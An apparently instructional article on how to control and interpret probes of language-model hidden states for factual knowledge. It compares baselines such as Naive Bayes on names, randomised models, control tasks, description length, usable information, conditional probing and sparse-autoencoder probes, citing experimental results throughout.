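The count is how many times a token occurs in the names of training subjects with that object. Adding 1 to this count means a token can make an object unlikely but can't rule it out.

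Suppose that 9% of the training facts about manufacturers have the answer IBM and 5% have BMW. The token "BMW" occurs 40 times in the names of BMW's products and never in the names of IBM's. For a test subject called "BMW E9", that token favours BMW by about 41 to 1. IBM is the more common answer, but the combined odds still favour BMW by about 0.05 × 41 to 0.09 × 1, or 23 to 1.

| Relations | Class prior | Naive Bayes |
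|---|---|---|
| All 41 | 17.3% | 24.6% |
| One-to-one (capitals) | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| One object per subject, shared by many subjects | 23.2% | 28.6% |
| Several objects per subject | 11.0% | 21.8% |
| "Member of" only | 2.2% | 59.6% |
| "Manufacturer" only | 8.9% | 62.0% |

The assumption holds for capitals but fails badly for products, whose names often include the maker. For "member of", the classifier seems to have learned that anything with "football" in its name belongs to FIFA. A probe on hidden states can learn the same rules.

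### Randomising the target model

These predictors show that the training facts contain useful patterns, but a tuned prompt might not use them. To test whether it does, Zhong and colleagues removed BERT's knowledge and tuned the prompts again.

The random-model control keeps BERT's architecture but replaces all its weights with random numbers. Tuning a prompt through a completely random network is hard, so a failure there might hide what the prompt could learn. The random-embedding control therefore replaces only the token embeddings and leaves the other layers unchanged. All the weights of both randomised networks were also trained, to see how much a more flexible learner could get from the same facts.

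The table gives averages over their results for the 41 relations.

| Method | Random model | Random embeddings | Pretrained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 0.0% | 4.0% | 42.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 16.6% | 20.3% | 48.6% |
| Training all weights | 21.0% | 25.8% | – |

With the random model, OptiPrompt got nearly all its correct answers by giving the most common answer, such as Antarctica for continents. Training all the weights also picked up patterns in names. On manufacturers, this method scored 70.2% with the random model, compared with 8.9% for OptiPrompt. This is possible because even a random network gives "BMW" and "IBM" different vectors, and a flexible learner can connect those vectors to the right answers.

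AutoPrompt exploits the training facts, but its search needs a working network to do so, so its 0.0% on the control is not reassuring. When Zhong and colleagues examined its prompts for the pretrained BERT, they found six relations for which the prompt produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. For "position held", it always produced "bishop". The class prior is a useful check on the control, since a control that scores far below it has mostly failed to train.

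Prompts in ordinary English can have the same problem. LPAQA's prompt for "position held" differs from the handwritten one only by the "a" in "has the position of a". Adding that word raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%, while the true share in LAMA is 27.3%.

The controls also help compare models. On a slightly smaller test set, OptiPrompt scored 50.8% with BERT-base and 52.7% with BERT-large, but 19.9% and 19.3% with random versions of the same models. BERT-large's lead therefore probably doesn't come from OptiPrompt learning more from the training facts.

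### Easy and hard facts

Subtracting the control score from the real one may understate what a probe reveals, because it treats every guessable fact as one that BERT hasn't stored, and BERT may well have stored many of them. For OptiPrompt, the subtraction gives 48.6 − 16.6 = 32.0%, hardly more than the 31.1% that handwritten prompts get without training, so tuning would seem to have revealed almost nothing.

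Zhong and colleagues instead split the test set into easy facts, which Naive Bayes or either of the two fully trained random networks gets right, and hard facts, which all three get wrong.

| Method | Easy (10,546 facts) | Hard (23,493 facts) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| LPAQA | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt beats the handwritten prompts by 26.7 points on easy facts, which the controls could guess, but by only 2.4 points on hard ones. Weighted by the number of facts in each group, about five-sixths of its gain comes from easy facts. OptiPrompt gains 34.1 points on easy facts and 8.7 on hard ones, and with the same weighting about a third of its gain comes from hard facts. This is fairly good evidence that OptiPrompt retrieves facts from BERT that handwritten prompts miss. For example, it correctly gives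 Ottawa as the place where the Canadian prime minister William Lyon Mackenzie King worked, while LPAQA gives London and AutoPrompt gives Montreal.

Results for single relations can differ considerably from the average. On the instruments that musicians play, OptiPrompt raised overall accuracy from 7.6% to 23.6%, but accuracy on the hard facts fell from 7.5% to 1.4% because the tuned prompt had mostly learned to answer "piano".

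The split is only approximate. A better guesser might get some of the hard facts right, so a correct answer to one doesn't prove that BERT stored it. The hard score can also be too low. The controls tend to predict common answers, so few hard facts have common answers, and a prompt that makes common answers more likely does badly on these facts even when BERT has stored them. For example, BERT placed the Welsh mountain Snowdon in Antarctica when given the AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt prompts, but answered "Europe" with LPAQA.

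### Control tasks and selectivity

Researchers studying grammar had already encountered probes that learn the task themselves. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed keeping the model and randomising the labels. They used part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe predicts from a word's hidden state whether it is a noun, a verb and so on. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

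For example, in a task with only two tags, tossing a coin for each word might make "river" a verb, "sing" a verb and "cloud" a noun. Suppose a small probe scores 95% on the real tags and 60% on the random ones, while a large probe scores 96% and 90%. The small probe's selectivity is 35 points and the large probe's is 6. The large probe is slightly more accurate on the real tags, but its 90% on the random ones shows that it can memorise words, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the hidden states.

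Hewitt and Liang found a similar contrast on the first layer of ELMo, with 45 tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe but lost most of the selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the usual way to limit a probe, but it didn't improve selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units improved selectivity and barely reduced accuracy.

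Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points less selective. The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes the input word easier to identify.

### Why random labels don't work for new subjects

A control task needs the same words in training and testing. Hewitt and Liang note that the best possible control accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. If 95 of 100 test words occur in training and there are two equally likely tags, a probe that has memorized the tag of every training word scores 97.5% on average.

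A factual probe is tested on subjects that don't appear in its training data. If a tester gave every person a random birthplace, memorising the birthplaces in the training set wouldn't help with anyone in the test set. Every probe, from the simplest linear one to the largest decoder, would score at chance. Selectivity would then be accuracy minus a constant, so it would rank the probes exactly as accuracy does.

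A control task could give a misleading result here. Naive Bayes scores 62.0% on manufacturers without looking at a language model. With random manufacturers, it could do no better than always guessing the most common one, which would be right about 9% of the time. Its selectivity would therefore be about 53 points, twice that of the linear probe on ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, recommends control tasks as a standard for probing and treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property. High selectivity does not reliably show this when the test subjects are new.

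Randomising the model or its embeddings removes the stored facts but keeps the real labels, so the probe can still learn the common answers and the links between names and answers. This control measures how well the probe can predict answers from those patterns alone.

Random labels remain useful if they are attached to something that does appear in both the training and test data. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, did this with hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning. They inserted each state into a prompt that asks only for the answer, and trained a linear probe to predict whether the model would then answer correctly. Training and testing shared no questions, but they did share positions in the reasoning, and states from earlier positions led to correct answers more often. A probe could therefore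 score well by detecting only a state's position.

Two controls tested how much the probe relied on position. One gave all states at the same position the same random label, and the other shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe had an average AUC of 0.836 over 25 tasks, compared with 0.615 and 0.552 for the controls, so position explains only a small part of the probe's success.

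The second control is easy to adapt to a truth probe by shuffling the true and false labels among statements with the same answer. In a set of statements about chemical elements, those with the answer "solid" would still be labeled true nine times out of ten, but for a random selection of elements. A probe that scores about the same on the real and shuffled labels has learned little more than how often each answer is right.

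### How much data the probe needs

Accuracy at the end of training doesn't show how hard the task was to learn. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure this difficulty in bits. They imagine that Alice has the hidden states and the labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe, sending a label to which the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is close to zero when the probe is confident and correct.

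Bob doesn't have a trained probe at the start, so the method, called the online code, builds one along the way. Alice sends a first block of labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With $K$ possible labels and $t_i$ labels sent by the end of block $i$, the total is

$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right).$$

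Here $S$ is the number of blocks, $x$ the hidden states, $y$ the labels, and $\theta_i$ the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples.

Suppose there are 1,000 true-or-false labels and two probes that learn at different speeds but end up equally good. The table shows the typical probability each probe gives to the correct label, and the resulting loss.

| Labels | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
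| First 100, uncompressed | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Next 100 | 0.80, 32 bits | 0.60, 74 bits |
| Next 300 | 0.90, 46 bits | 0.70, 154 bits |
| Last 500 | 0.95, 37 bits | 0.95, 37 bits |
| Total | 215 bits | 365 bits |

Voita and Titov measured description length on Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a large neural network as the probe. On ELMo's word vectors before context is added, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. The description length was still much shorter for the real tags (173,000 bits) than for the random ones (302,000 bits). Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

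Description length also separated trained from random models more clearly than accuracy did. On part-of-speech tagging, a probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.8% with the trained model and 95.7% when the weights above the word vectors were random. Encoding the labels took 192,000 bits with the trained model and 294,000 with the random one.

A second version of the method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes unneeded units during training. The probe's later hidden layers shrank to between 33 and 75 units for the real tags, but kept 137 to 481 for the random ones. The online code gives similar results and is easier to run, because it only requires training an ordinary probe several times.

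Measuring description length also reduces the need to tune the probe against a control task. Voita (2020) points out in *mdl probes* that a probe tuned to do badly on one control task may not suit other tasks.

For factual probes, though, a short description length is not evidence that the model stores the facts. A probe can learn to always answer "Antarctica" from very few examples, which shortens the code considerably. The tester should compute the description length for the probe, for a predictor that sees only the names, and for a randomised copy of the model, and compare the three. As with training and test sets, each subject should appear in only one block.

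### What the controls fail to measure

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, worked out what selectivity estimates. They measured it with the probe's loss instead of its accuracy. Let $I$ be the information that the hidden states carry about the real labels, $d$ the amount by which the probe's loss exceeds that of an ideal predictor on the real task, and $d_c$ the same excess on the control task. Then, apart from a constant,

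$$\text{loss}_{\text{control}}-\text{loss}_{\text{real}}=I-d+d_c.$$

If the hidden states carry 0.6 bits and the probe falls short by 0.1 bits on the real task and 0.4 on the control, the difference is 0.9 bits, 50% more than the true value. The errors cancel if the shortfalls $d$ and $d_c$ are equal, but nobody can check this, because computing them requires knowing the ideal predictor. Selectivity is therefore better for spotting a suspicious probe than for measuring information.

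Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that randomising the labels and randomising the hidden states are equivalent if the randomisation is perfect. Their experiments support this only weakly. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, the two criteria had rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.16 in three languages. They count this as strong agreement because accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion correlate about as weakly. The equivalence doesn't apply in factual probing, since a randomised network still carries the subject's name.

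In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) compared two ordinary probes of GPT-2 with a tuned prefix, a set of trained vectors placed before the input. They ran each method with real and random part-of-speech tags, on both the pretrained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights.

| Method | Pretrained, real tags | Pretrained, random tags | Random weights, real tags | Random weights, random tags |
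|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned prefix | 94.28% | 74.48% | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| Neural network | 94.01% | 69.58% | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 38.84% | 35.76% |

The prefix is the worst method by one kind of control, selectivity, because it scores 74.48% on tags that mean nothing. It is the best by the other, the random-weights test, because there it does barely better than always giving the most common tag (12.58%).

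Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe, which the table clearly supports. Pretrained hidden states can help a probe learn random labels, perhaps by making words easier to tell apart. Li and colleagues' other conclusion, that the prefix learns little by itself, is less convincing, because with the pretrained GPT-2 the prefix learned arbitrary tags for a large share of the vocabulary. The prefix seems to need a working network to learn, much as AutoPrompt does, so a low score on a random network can't rule out that a tuned prompt learned its answers from the training facts.

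### Which controls to run

Every comparison should start with the class prior and Naive Bayes, fitted to the same facts the probe trains on. They take seconds to run and need no access to the model. The tester then trains the probe again on randomised copies of the target model, using several random seeds and choosing settings such as the learning rate afresh. Finally, the tester labels a test fact easy if Naive Bayes or most runs of a randomised control get it right, and reports results for easy and hard facts separately.

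| Method | Further controls | Result that should stop the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Trained prompt | Train all the weights of a randomised copy; count how often the prompt gives the most common answer, for real subjects and for invented ones | The prompt has no lead over the best untuned prompt on hard facts |
| Linear probe | Shuffle the labels within each answer; compare description lengths for the real model, the randomised copy and the names | The names, the randomised copy or the shuffled labels give about the same score |
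| Large trained decoder | Retrain the whole decoder on hidden states from a randomised copy, and again on the subject's name as plain text | Either retrained decoder does about as well on the same facts |

Small differences in score shouldn't decide whether the method reveals facts stored in the target model. If one method is right and the other wrong on 200 of 1,000 test facts, the gap between their scores has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a lead of less than 3 points could easily be chance.

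The invented subjects matter most for trained prompts, because they test the prompt on the pretrained model, where the prompt can learn. If a trained prompt leads the model to give IBM as the employer of most of a hundred invented people, the model's correct IBM answers about real people are weak evidence that it knows where they worked.

Large decoders need the strictest controls. Sutter and colleagues (2025), cited by Barez and colleagues, show that a sufficiently complex mapping can make even a randomly initialised network appear to implement a chosen algorithm. A random BERT got 70.2% of manufacturers right after all its weights were trained, and a modern decoder is far larger. If the decoder is itself a pretrained language model, its weights may also already store the answer, so that it needs only the subject's name from the hidden states. A linear probe's low control score therefore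 doesn't show that a decoder trained on the same facts would score low too, and the controls have to be run on the decoder at its full size.

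## Measuring what a new probe adds to the baselines

A probe can pass every control on its training facts and still reveal nothing that a simpler method would miss. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, asked two models for the catalogue numbers of computer-security weaknesses and attack techniques, and trained probes to detect replies containing invented numbers. For Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on hidden states alone reached an AUC of 0.944, while a classifier given only the number the model had written reached 0.983. A baseline that combined several such sources of information reached 0.9889, and adding the hidden states raised this to 0.9905.

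The 0.944 shows that the hidden states carry a signal, but the tester already had nearly all of it. The standard definition of "adding information" from information theory doesn't make sense for hidden states, so the tester needs a different one to measure what a probe adds.

### Why Shannon information can't increase

In Shannon's theory, the information that a hidden state $R$ carries about a label $Y$ is

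$$I(Y;R)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid R).$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and $H(Y\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal predictor that sees $R$. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a model's hidden states cannot contain more information about the label than the input text $X$ does, so $I(Y;R)\le I(Y;X)$. The model computes its hidden states from the text alone, so an ideal predictor could work out from the text anything it could work out from the hidden states. If no two sentences produce the same hidden states, an ideal decoder could also recover the text from them, and the two quantities are equal. By this measure, BERT's hidden states would then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself.

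Shannon information can't distinguish a model that has stored a fact from one that has stored nothing. The question "What is the capital of Uganda?" has one right answer, so an ideal predictor given the question has no uncertainty about the answer. An ideal predictor given only the hidden states of an untrained network has no uncertainty either, as long as the question can be recovered from them.

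Pimentel and colleagues also argued that testers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however large. A real probe's loss can't be lower than $H(Y\mid R)$, except by chance in a finite sample, so the best probe gives the closest estimate. This contradicts the usual advice to prefer small probes, including the advice based on control tasks. They then measured how much more BERT reveals than a simpler input $c(R)$, such as a fixed vector for each word that ignores the rest of the sentence:

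$$G=H(Y\mid c(R))-H(Y\mid R).$$

For the grammatical relations between words, the gain over such word vectors was at most 12% of the total uncertainty in each of 11 languages. For parts of speech, BERT beat the word vectors in only five languages, and in Turkish the gain was −4.2%. Ideal predictors could not produce a negative gain, because BERT's hidden states also identify the word. The real probes did because they had to learn from limited data, and the word vectors were easier to use. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should define how easily information can be extracted.

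### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had just published such a definition. It replaces the ideal predictor with the best one from a chosen set $\mathcal V$, for example all linear classifiers. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any predictor $f$ in the set can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right].$$

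Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that $f$ gives to the correct label after seeing $X$. The usable information is the reduction in loss compared with the best predictor that sees no input at all:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

With equal numbers of true and false statements, the best classifier without any input has a loss of 1 bit per statement. If the best linear classifier on the hidden states has a loss of 0.6 bits per statement, the hidden states carry 0.4 bits per statement of linearly usable information about truth.

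Under this definition, computation can create information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. In Shannon's sense, it carries as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For any realistic reader, it carries almost none until it is decrypted. A language model does something similar to decryption when it processes a question. A linear classifier trained on other countries can't predict "Kampala" from the name "Uganda", but it might be able to predict it from a hidden state if the model has retrieved the capital from its weights.

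Usable information equals Shannon information when $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function. When $\mathcal V$ contains only linear predictions of a number with a fixed amount of noise, usable information equals $R^2$ multiplied by the variance of the true values, so Gurnee and Tegmark's $R^2$ for place coordinates was already a measure of usable information.

The result depends on the choice of $\mathcal V$, so the report should state it. As *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes, a hidden state can encode a label in a highly nonlinear way. It then carries a lot of Shannon information about the label but little that a linear probe can use. $\mathcal V$ must include predictors that ignore the input, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If a measured value is clearly below zero, training has gone wrong. Usable information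 takes more data to estimate reliably when $\mathcal V$ is larger.

### Combining the probe with the baseline

Most papers measure a probe's contribution by subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) showed in *Conditional probing* how this can mislead. A hidden state might encode the right answers only for the cases the baseline gets wrong. The probe's score would then be low and the difference negative, even though the hidden state contains the information the baseline lacks.

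They proposed training one classifier on the baseline $B$ alone and another on the baseline together with the hidden state. The difference between their losses estimates the conditional usable information:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,R).$$

Subtracting and combining give the same result for ideal predictors whenever the baseline can be computed from the hidden state, but they can differ considerably for real probes.

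In an invented example, a test set has 1,000 statements, half of them true. The baseline is always right and fully confident about the 600 statements on well-known subjects. It gives a probability of 0.5 to each of the 400 on obscure subjects, so it gets half of those right by guessing. Probe A gives the same probabilities as the baseline. Probe B gives 0.5 to every statement on a well-known subject, but classifies three-quarters of the obscure ones correctly, with 75% confidence in each answer.

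| Input | Accuracy | Loss per statement | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 0.40 bits | 0.60 bits |
| Probe A | 80% | 0.40 bits | 0.60 bits |
| Probe B | 60% | 0.92 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Baseline and probe A | 80% | 0.40 bits | 0.60 bits |
| Baseline and probe B | 90% | 0.32 bits | 0.68 bits |

Probe A is far more accurate than probe B, but adding it to the baseline does not improve accuracy. Although probe B scores 20 points below the baseline, combining it with the baseline raises accuracy by 10 points. A paper that compared only the separate scores of probe B and the baseline would miss this gain and report a failure.

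Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's is misleading mainly when the probe does about as well as the baseline or worse. A probe with clearly lower loss than the baseline must add something to it, because a classifier that combines the two could use only the probe's output and do at least as well as the probe.

Hewitt and colleagues compared two ways to measure what ELMo's layers add to its plain word vectors about parts of speech. Subtracting the word vectors' score from each layer's score gave 0.20 bits for the first layer above them and 0.16 for the second. Giving the probe the word vectors together with each layer raised the figures to 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the difference between the layers. The second layer had mostly lost information that the word vectors already supplied. Hewitt and colleagues also found that in RoBERTa, part-of-speech information missing from the word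 vectors remained usable in much deeper layers than subtraction had suggested.

### Baselines that know the facts themselves

In a grammar task, the sentence contains everything needed to find the label. Judging whether a factual statement is true requires knowledge from outside the sentence, so the accuracy of a text-only baseline depends on what the baseline model has learned. Suppose a tester trains a probe to recognise true statements and uses a leading commercial model as the text-only baseline. If the commercial model labels almost every statement correctly, the target model's hidden states can add almost nothing. This is not evidence that the target model lacks the facts, because both models may have learned them from the same Wikipedia pages.

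The right baseline depends on the claim. To show that the target model stores certain facts, a tester needs baselines that can learn patterns from the training facts but start with no factual knowledge, such as Naive Bayes on the names or a randomised copy of the target model. Pretrained sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a language model produces to summarise a text, are unsuitable here because they can encode facts too.

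If the claim is instead that hidden states contain information about the target model itself, such as whether its next answer will be correct, an outside model with good factual knowledge is a fair baseline and a hard one to beat. It has no access to the target model's memory, but it can often predict which questions are hard.

| Baseline | What a gain over it rules out | What no gain can mean |
|---|---|---|
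| Word counts on names or questions | The probe learned only simple patterns in the words | The probe may have learned the same patterns |
| Question difficulty, from topic or popularity | The probe only recognises easy questions | The probe may measure difficulty |
| Another language model reading the same text | General knowledge explains the result | Both models may have stored the same facts |

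### Running the paired test

A tester can turn conditional probing into a practical comparison in five steps.

1. Fix the facts, labels and folds, and keep all questions about a subject in the same fold.
2. Choose the minimum gain that would count as useful, and a rule for picking the layer, before looking at any test results.
3. Tune the baselines and the probe inside the training folds, with similar effort for each.
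4. Train the combined classifier without the probe and again with it, on the same folds.
5. Calculate a confidence interval for the difference by resampling whole subjects.

Step 4 can give a misleading result if the tester joins the hidden state and the baseline into one input. A hidden state may have 4,096 numbers and the baseline only five, so a classifier trained on both may overfit the hidden state and give the baseline's numbers too little weight. The combination can then score lower than the baseline alone, even when the hidden state contains useful information.

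Li, Ma and Wang avoided this by training a separate classifier on each source of information and a second-level classifier on their scores. Adding the hidden states gave the second-level classifier only one more number per reply. They trained it on scores for replies that the first-level classifiers had not seen, because otherwise an overfitted probe would have looked more reliable than it was. They also checked that the combined baseline was not much worse than any of its parts, because adding the hidden states to a badly built combination could produce an artificial gain.

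A probe's apparent contribution can depend heavily on the strength of the baseline. On multiple-choice questions about computer security, adding Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states to the baseline raised the AUC from 0.747 to 0.806, a gain of 0.060. That baseline included the text of the chosen option but not the explanation Llama wrote with it. When the baseline included the full reply, adding the hidden states raised the AUC from 0.769 to 0.808. This gain of 0.039 was a third smaller, even though the final classifier was slightly better.

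A poorly chosen probe can also hide a gain. On the same questions with Qwen, a linear probe added 0.029, but a small neural network on the same hidden states added only 0.005, too little to distinguish from zero. Step 3 therefore applies to the new probe as well as the baselines.

For step 5, the tester draws subjects at random with replacement until the sample has as many subjects as the original, and includes all the questions about each one. The tester then scores both classifiers on this sample and records the difference. After about 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Scoring both classifiers on the same sample removes variation that affects them equally, such as the effect of an unusually easy set of questions.

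Resampling single questions would make the interval too narrow. In the previous section's example, two methods differed on 200 of 1,000 facts, and the gap between them had a standard error of 1.4 points. If those facts cover 200 subjects with five questions each, and the differences between the methods have a correlation of 0.5 within a subject, the variance is $1+4\times0.5=3$ times as large. The standard error rises to 2.4 points, so even a lead of 4 points could be chance. To claim that the result holds for new relations, the tester should resample relations instead, and there may be only 41 of them.

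Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, used intervals of this kind for a probe that predicts when an irrelevant detail in a physics problem will lower a model's confidence in the right answer. They had 135 families of nearly identical problems and resampled whole families. The probe's AUC was 0.760, compared with 0.651 for a classifier based on the words of the problem and 0.727 for one based on how spread out the model's output probabilities were. They concluded that the probe was about as good as the output-based classifier. If they had compared the probe only with the word classifier, its lead would have looked more than three times as large.

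The minimum gain required of a new probe has to be achievable given the baseline's score. Li, Ma and Wang set a tolerance of 0.02 before they looked at the labels, and their strictest check required the whole interval for the gain to be above it. Only the multiple-choice result for Llama passed. But Qwen's baseline for invented catalogue numbers was already 0.9889, so even a perfect probe would have failed, because it could have added only 0.011.

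One solution is to divide the gain by the baseline's distance from a perfect score. By that measure, hidden states closed 14% of the gap for Qwen's catalogue numbers and 16% for its multiple-choice answers, although the raw gains were 0.0016 and 0.0289. Choosing harder facts may be better still, because a tiny gain near a perfect score can depend on a few grading errors.

### Adding sparse autoencoders to a toolkit

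A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few directions chosen from many thousands. Researchers hope that each direction, called a latent, corresponds to a recognisable concept. If so, a probe that uses latents should need less data and be less affected by noise than one that uses the raw hidden state.

Latents can't add Shannon information to the hidden state, because the autoencoder computes them from it, but they could make the information more usable. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they do, using a collection of 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. Some involve facts, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or a place is in Manhattan, while others concern grammar, emotion or news headlines.

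The five baseline methods were all trained on the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B: logistic regression, regression on a compressed version of the hidden state, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Each method had ten settings. The autoencoder probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes.

For each dataset, the researchers picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, first without the autoencoder probes in the toolkit and then with them. This imitates the choice a practitioner would face.

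With up to 1,024 training examples, the selection picked an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected an advantage to appear under harder conditions, so they cut the training data to as few as two examples and made one class up to 19 times as common as the other. The autoencoder probes did not improve average performance in either case.

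They also tried wrong labels and changes in the type of text. Validation scores are unreliable under those conditions, so they compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. The autoencoder probe gave no meaningful improvement with wrong labels and usually did worse when the type of text changed. For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French.

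Bricken and colleagues reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues later found a possible explanation. When they let autoencoder probes use every token in a text instead of only the last, the probes beat the ordinary methods on 19.6% of the datasets tested, up from 2.2%. But the ordinary methods still used only the last token. When they added an ordinary probe that also used every token, the share fell to 8.7%.

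The toolkit test can miss complementary information because it selects one method per dataset and doesn't combine the methods' scores. It would never select probe B from the invented example, because B scores only 60% alone. The results are therefore a good reason not to replace logistic regression with an autoencoder probe, but they are weaker evidence that latents contain no complementary information.

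The poor performance doesn't seem to be limited to language models. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained autoencoders on artificial hidden states built from 16,384 known directions, the kind of structure that autoencoders are designed to find. None of the types they tested recovered the directions perfectly, and probing results were again weak.

### Prompt features and question difficulty

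A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly may only be detecting hard questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested this with ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. The questions cover well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the models' training cutoff. The probe used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

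Kazei compared the probe with four baselines that had no access to the model. One counted the words in the question, and another used simple features such as the question's length and the year it mentioned. The third added the subject area, and the fourth also added whether the question was well known, obscure or after the cutoff. That last label makes it much easier to predict whether the model answered correctly, because Qwen3-1.7B got 62% of the well-known questions right, 33% of the obscure ones and 19% of those after the cutoff.

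For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe beat the strongest baseline by 2.4 percentage points on all questions and by 3.0 on questions from before the cutoff, but it was 2.5 points worse on obscure questions. The results varied by 3 to 6 points between folds, so these differences are hard to distinguish from zero. The hidden states were more useful for predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, where the probe led by 7.4 points.

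Small models' hidden states may sometimes predict correctness better than the question does. Kazei repeated the test on samples from PopQA and TriviaQA with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers.

| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +4.4 points | +9.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B | +5.8 points | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +24.9 points | +21.3 points |

Size doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model. Llama's margins were still 20.8 and 17.7 points when refusals were excluded. It had refused 63% of the PopQA questions, and an upcoming refusal might be easy for a probe to detect. Kazei suspects the difference comes from a stage in Llama 3's training that taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. Nobody has yet tested this by changing only that part of the training.

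The large margins may partly reflect weak baselines. Kazei describes the prompt features as probably a lower bound on what a text classifier could find. Word counts, for example, give little indication of whether an unfamiliar name belongs to someone famous, and almost any language model could do better. On the other hand, Kazei subtracted the baseline's accuracy from the probe's instead of combining the two predictors, which could hide a small complementary signal in Qwen.

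Another way to control for difficulty is to compare answers to the same question. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, used logic puzzles and a model that runs its layers four times for each token. After 48 tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.758, versus 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. On a second set of 1,164 puzzles, Kirin added features of the question to the baseline. The hidden states then added only about 0.05, with an interval that included zero.

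Yet across 73 pairs of attempts at the same puzzle, one correct and one incorrect, the probe scored the correct attempt higher 74% of the time. Puzzle difficulty can't explain that result, but a language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so the signal was also available in the text.

### When the gain survives a strong text baseline

Probes can beat text baselines by a wide margin. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict what kind of outside help a request needs, such as looking something up or changing a booking. They tested the probes on 220 requests with misleading wording. One asks how many cables are listed in a report titled "Current Stock", which sounds like a request for live data, although the number is in the question. Probes on four models beat the best classifier based on words or sentence embeddings by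 20 to 24 points.

That label depends only on the text, so a careful reader could assign it correctly without access to the model. The probes probably did better because models with 7 to 9 billion parameters capture the meaning of the requests better than a small embedding model does. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the larger models made information in the text more usable. This is a real gain over the baseline, but it doesn't reveal anything specific to one model.

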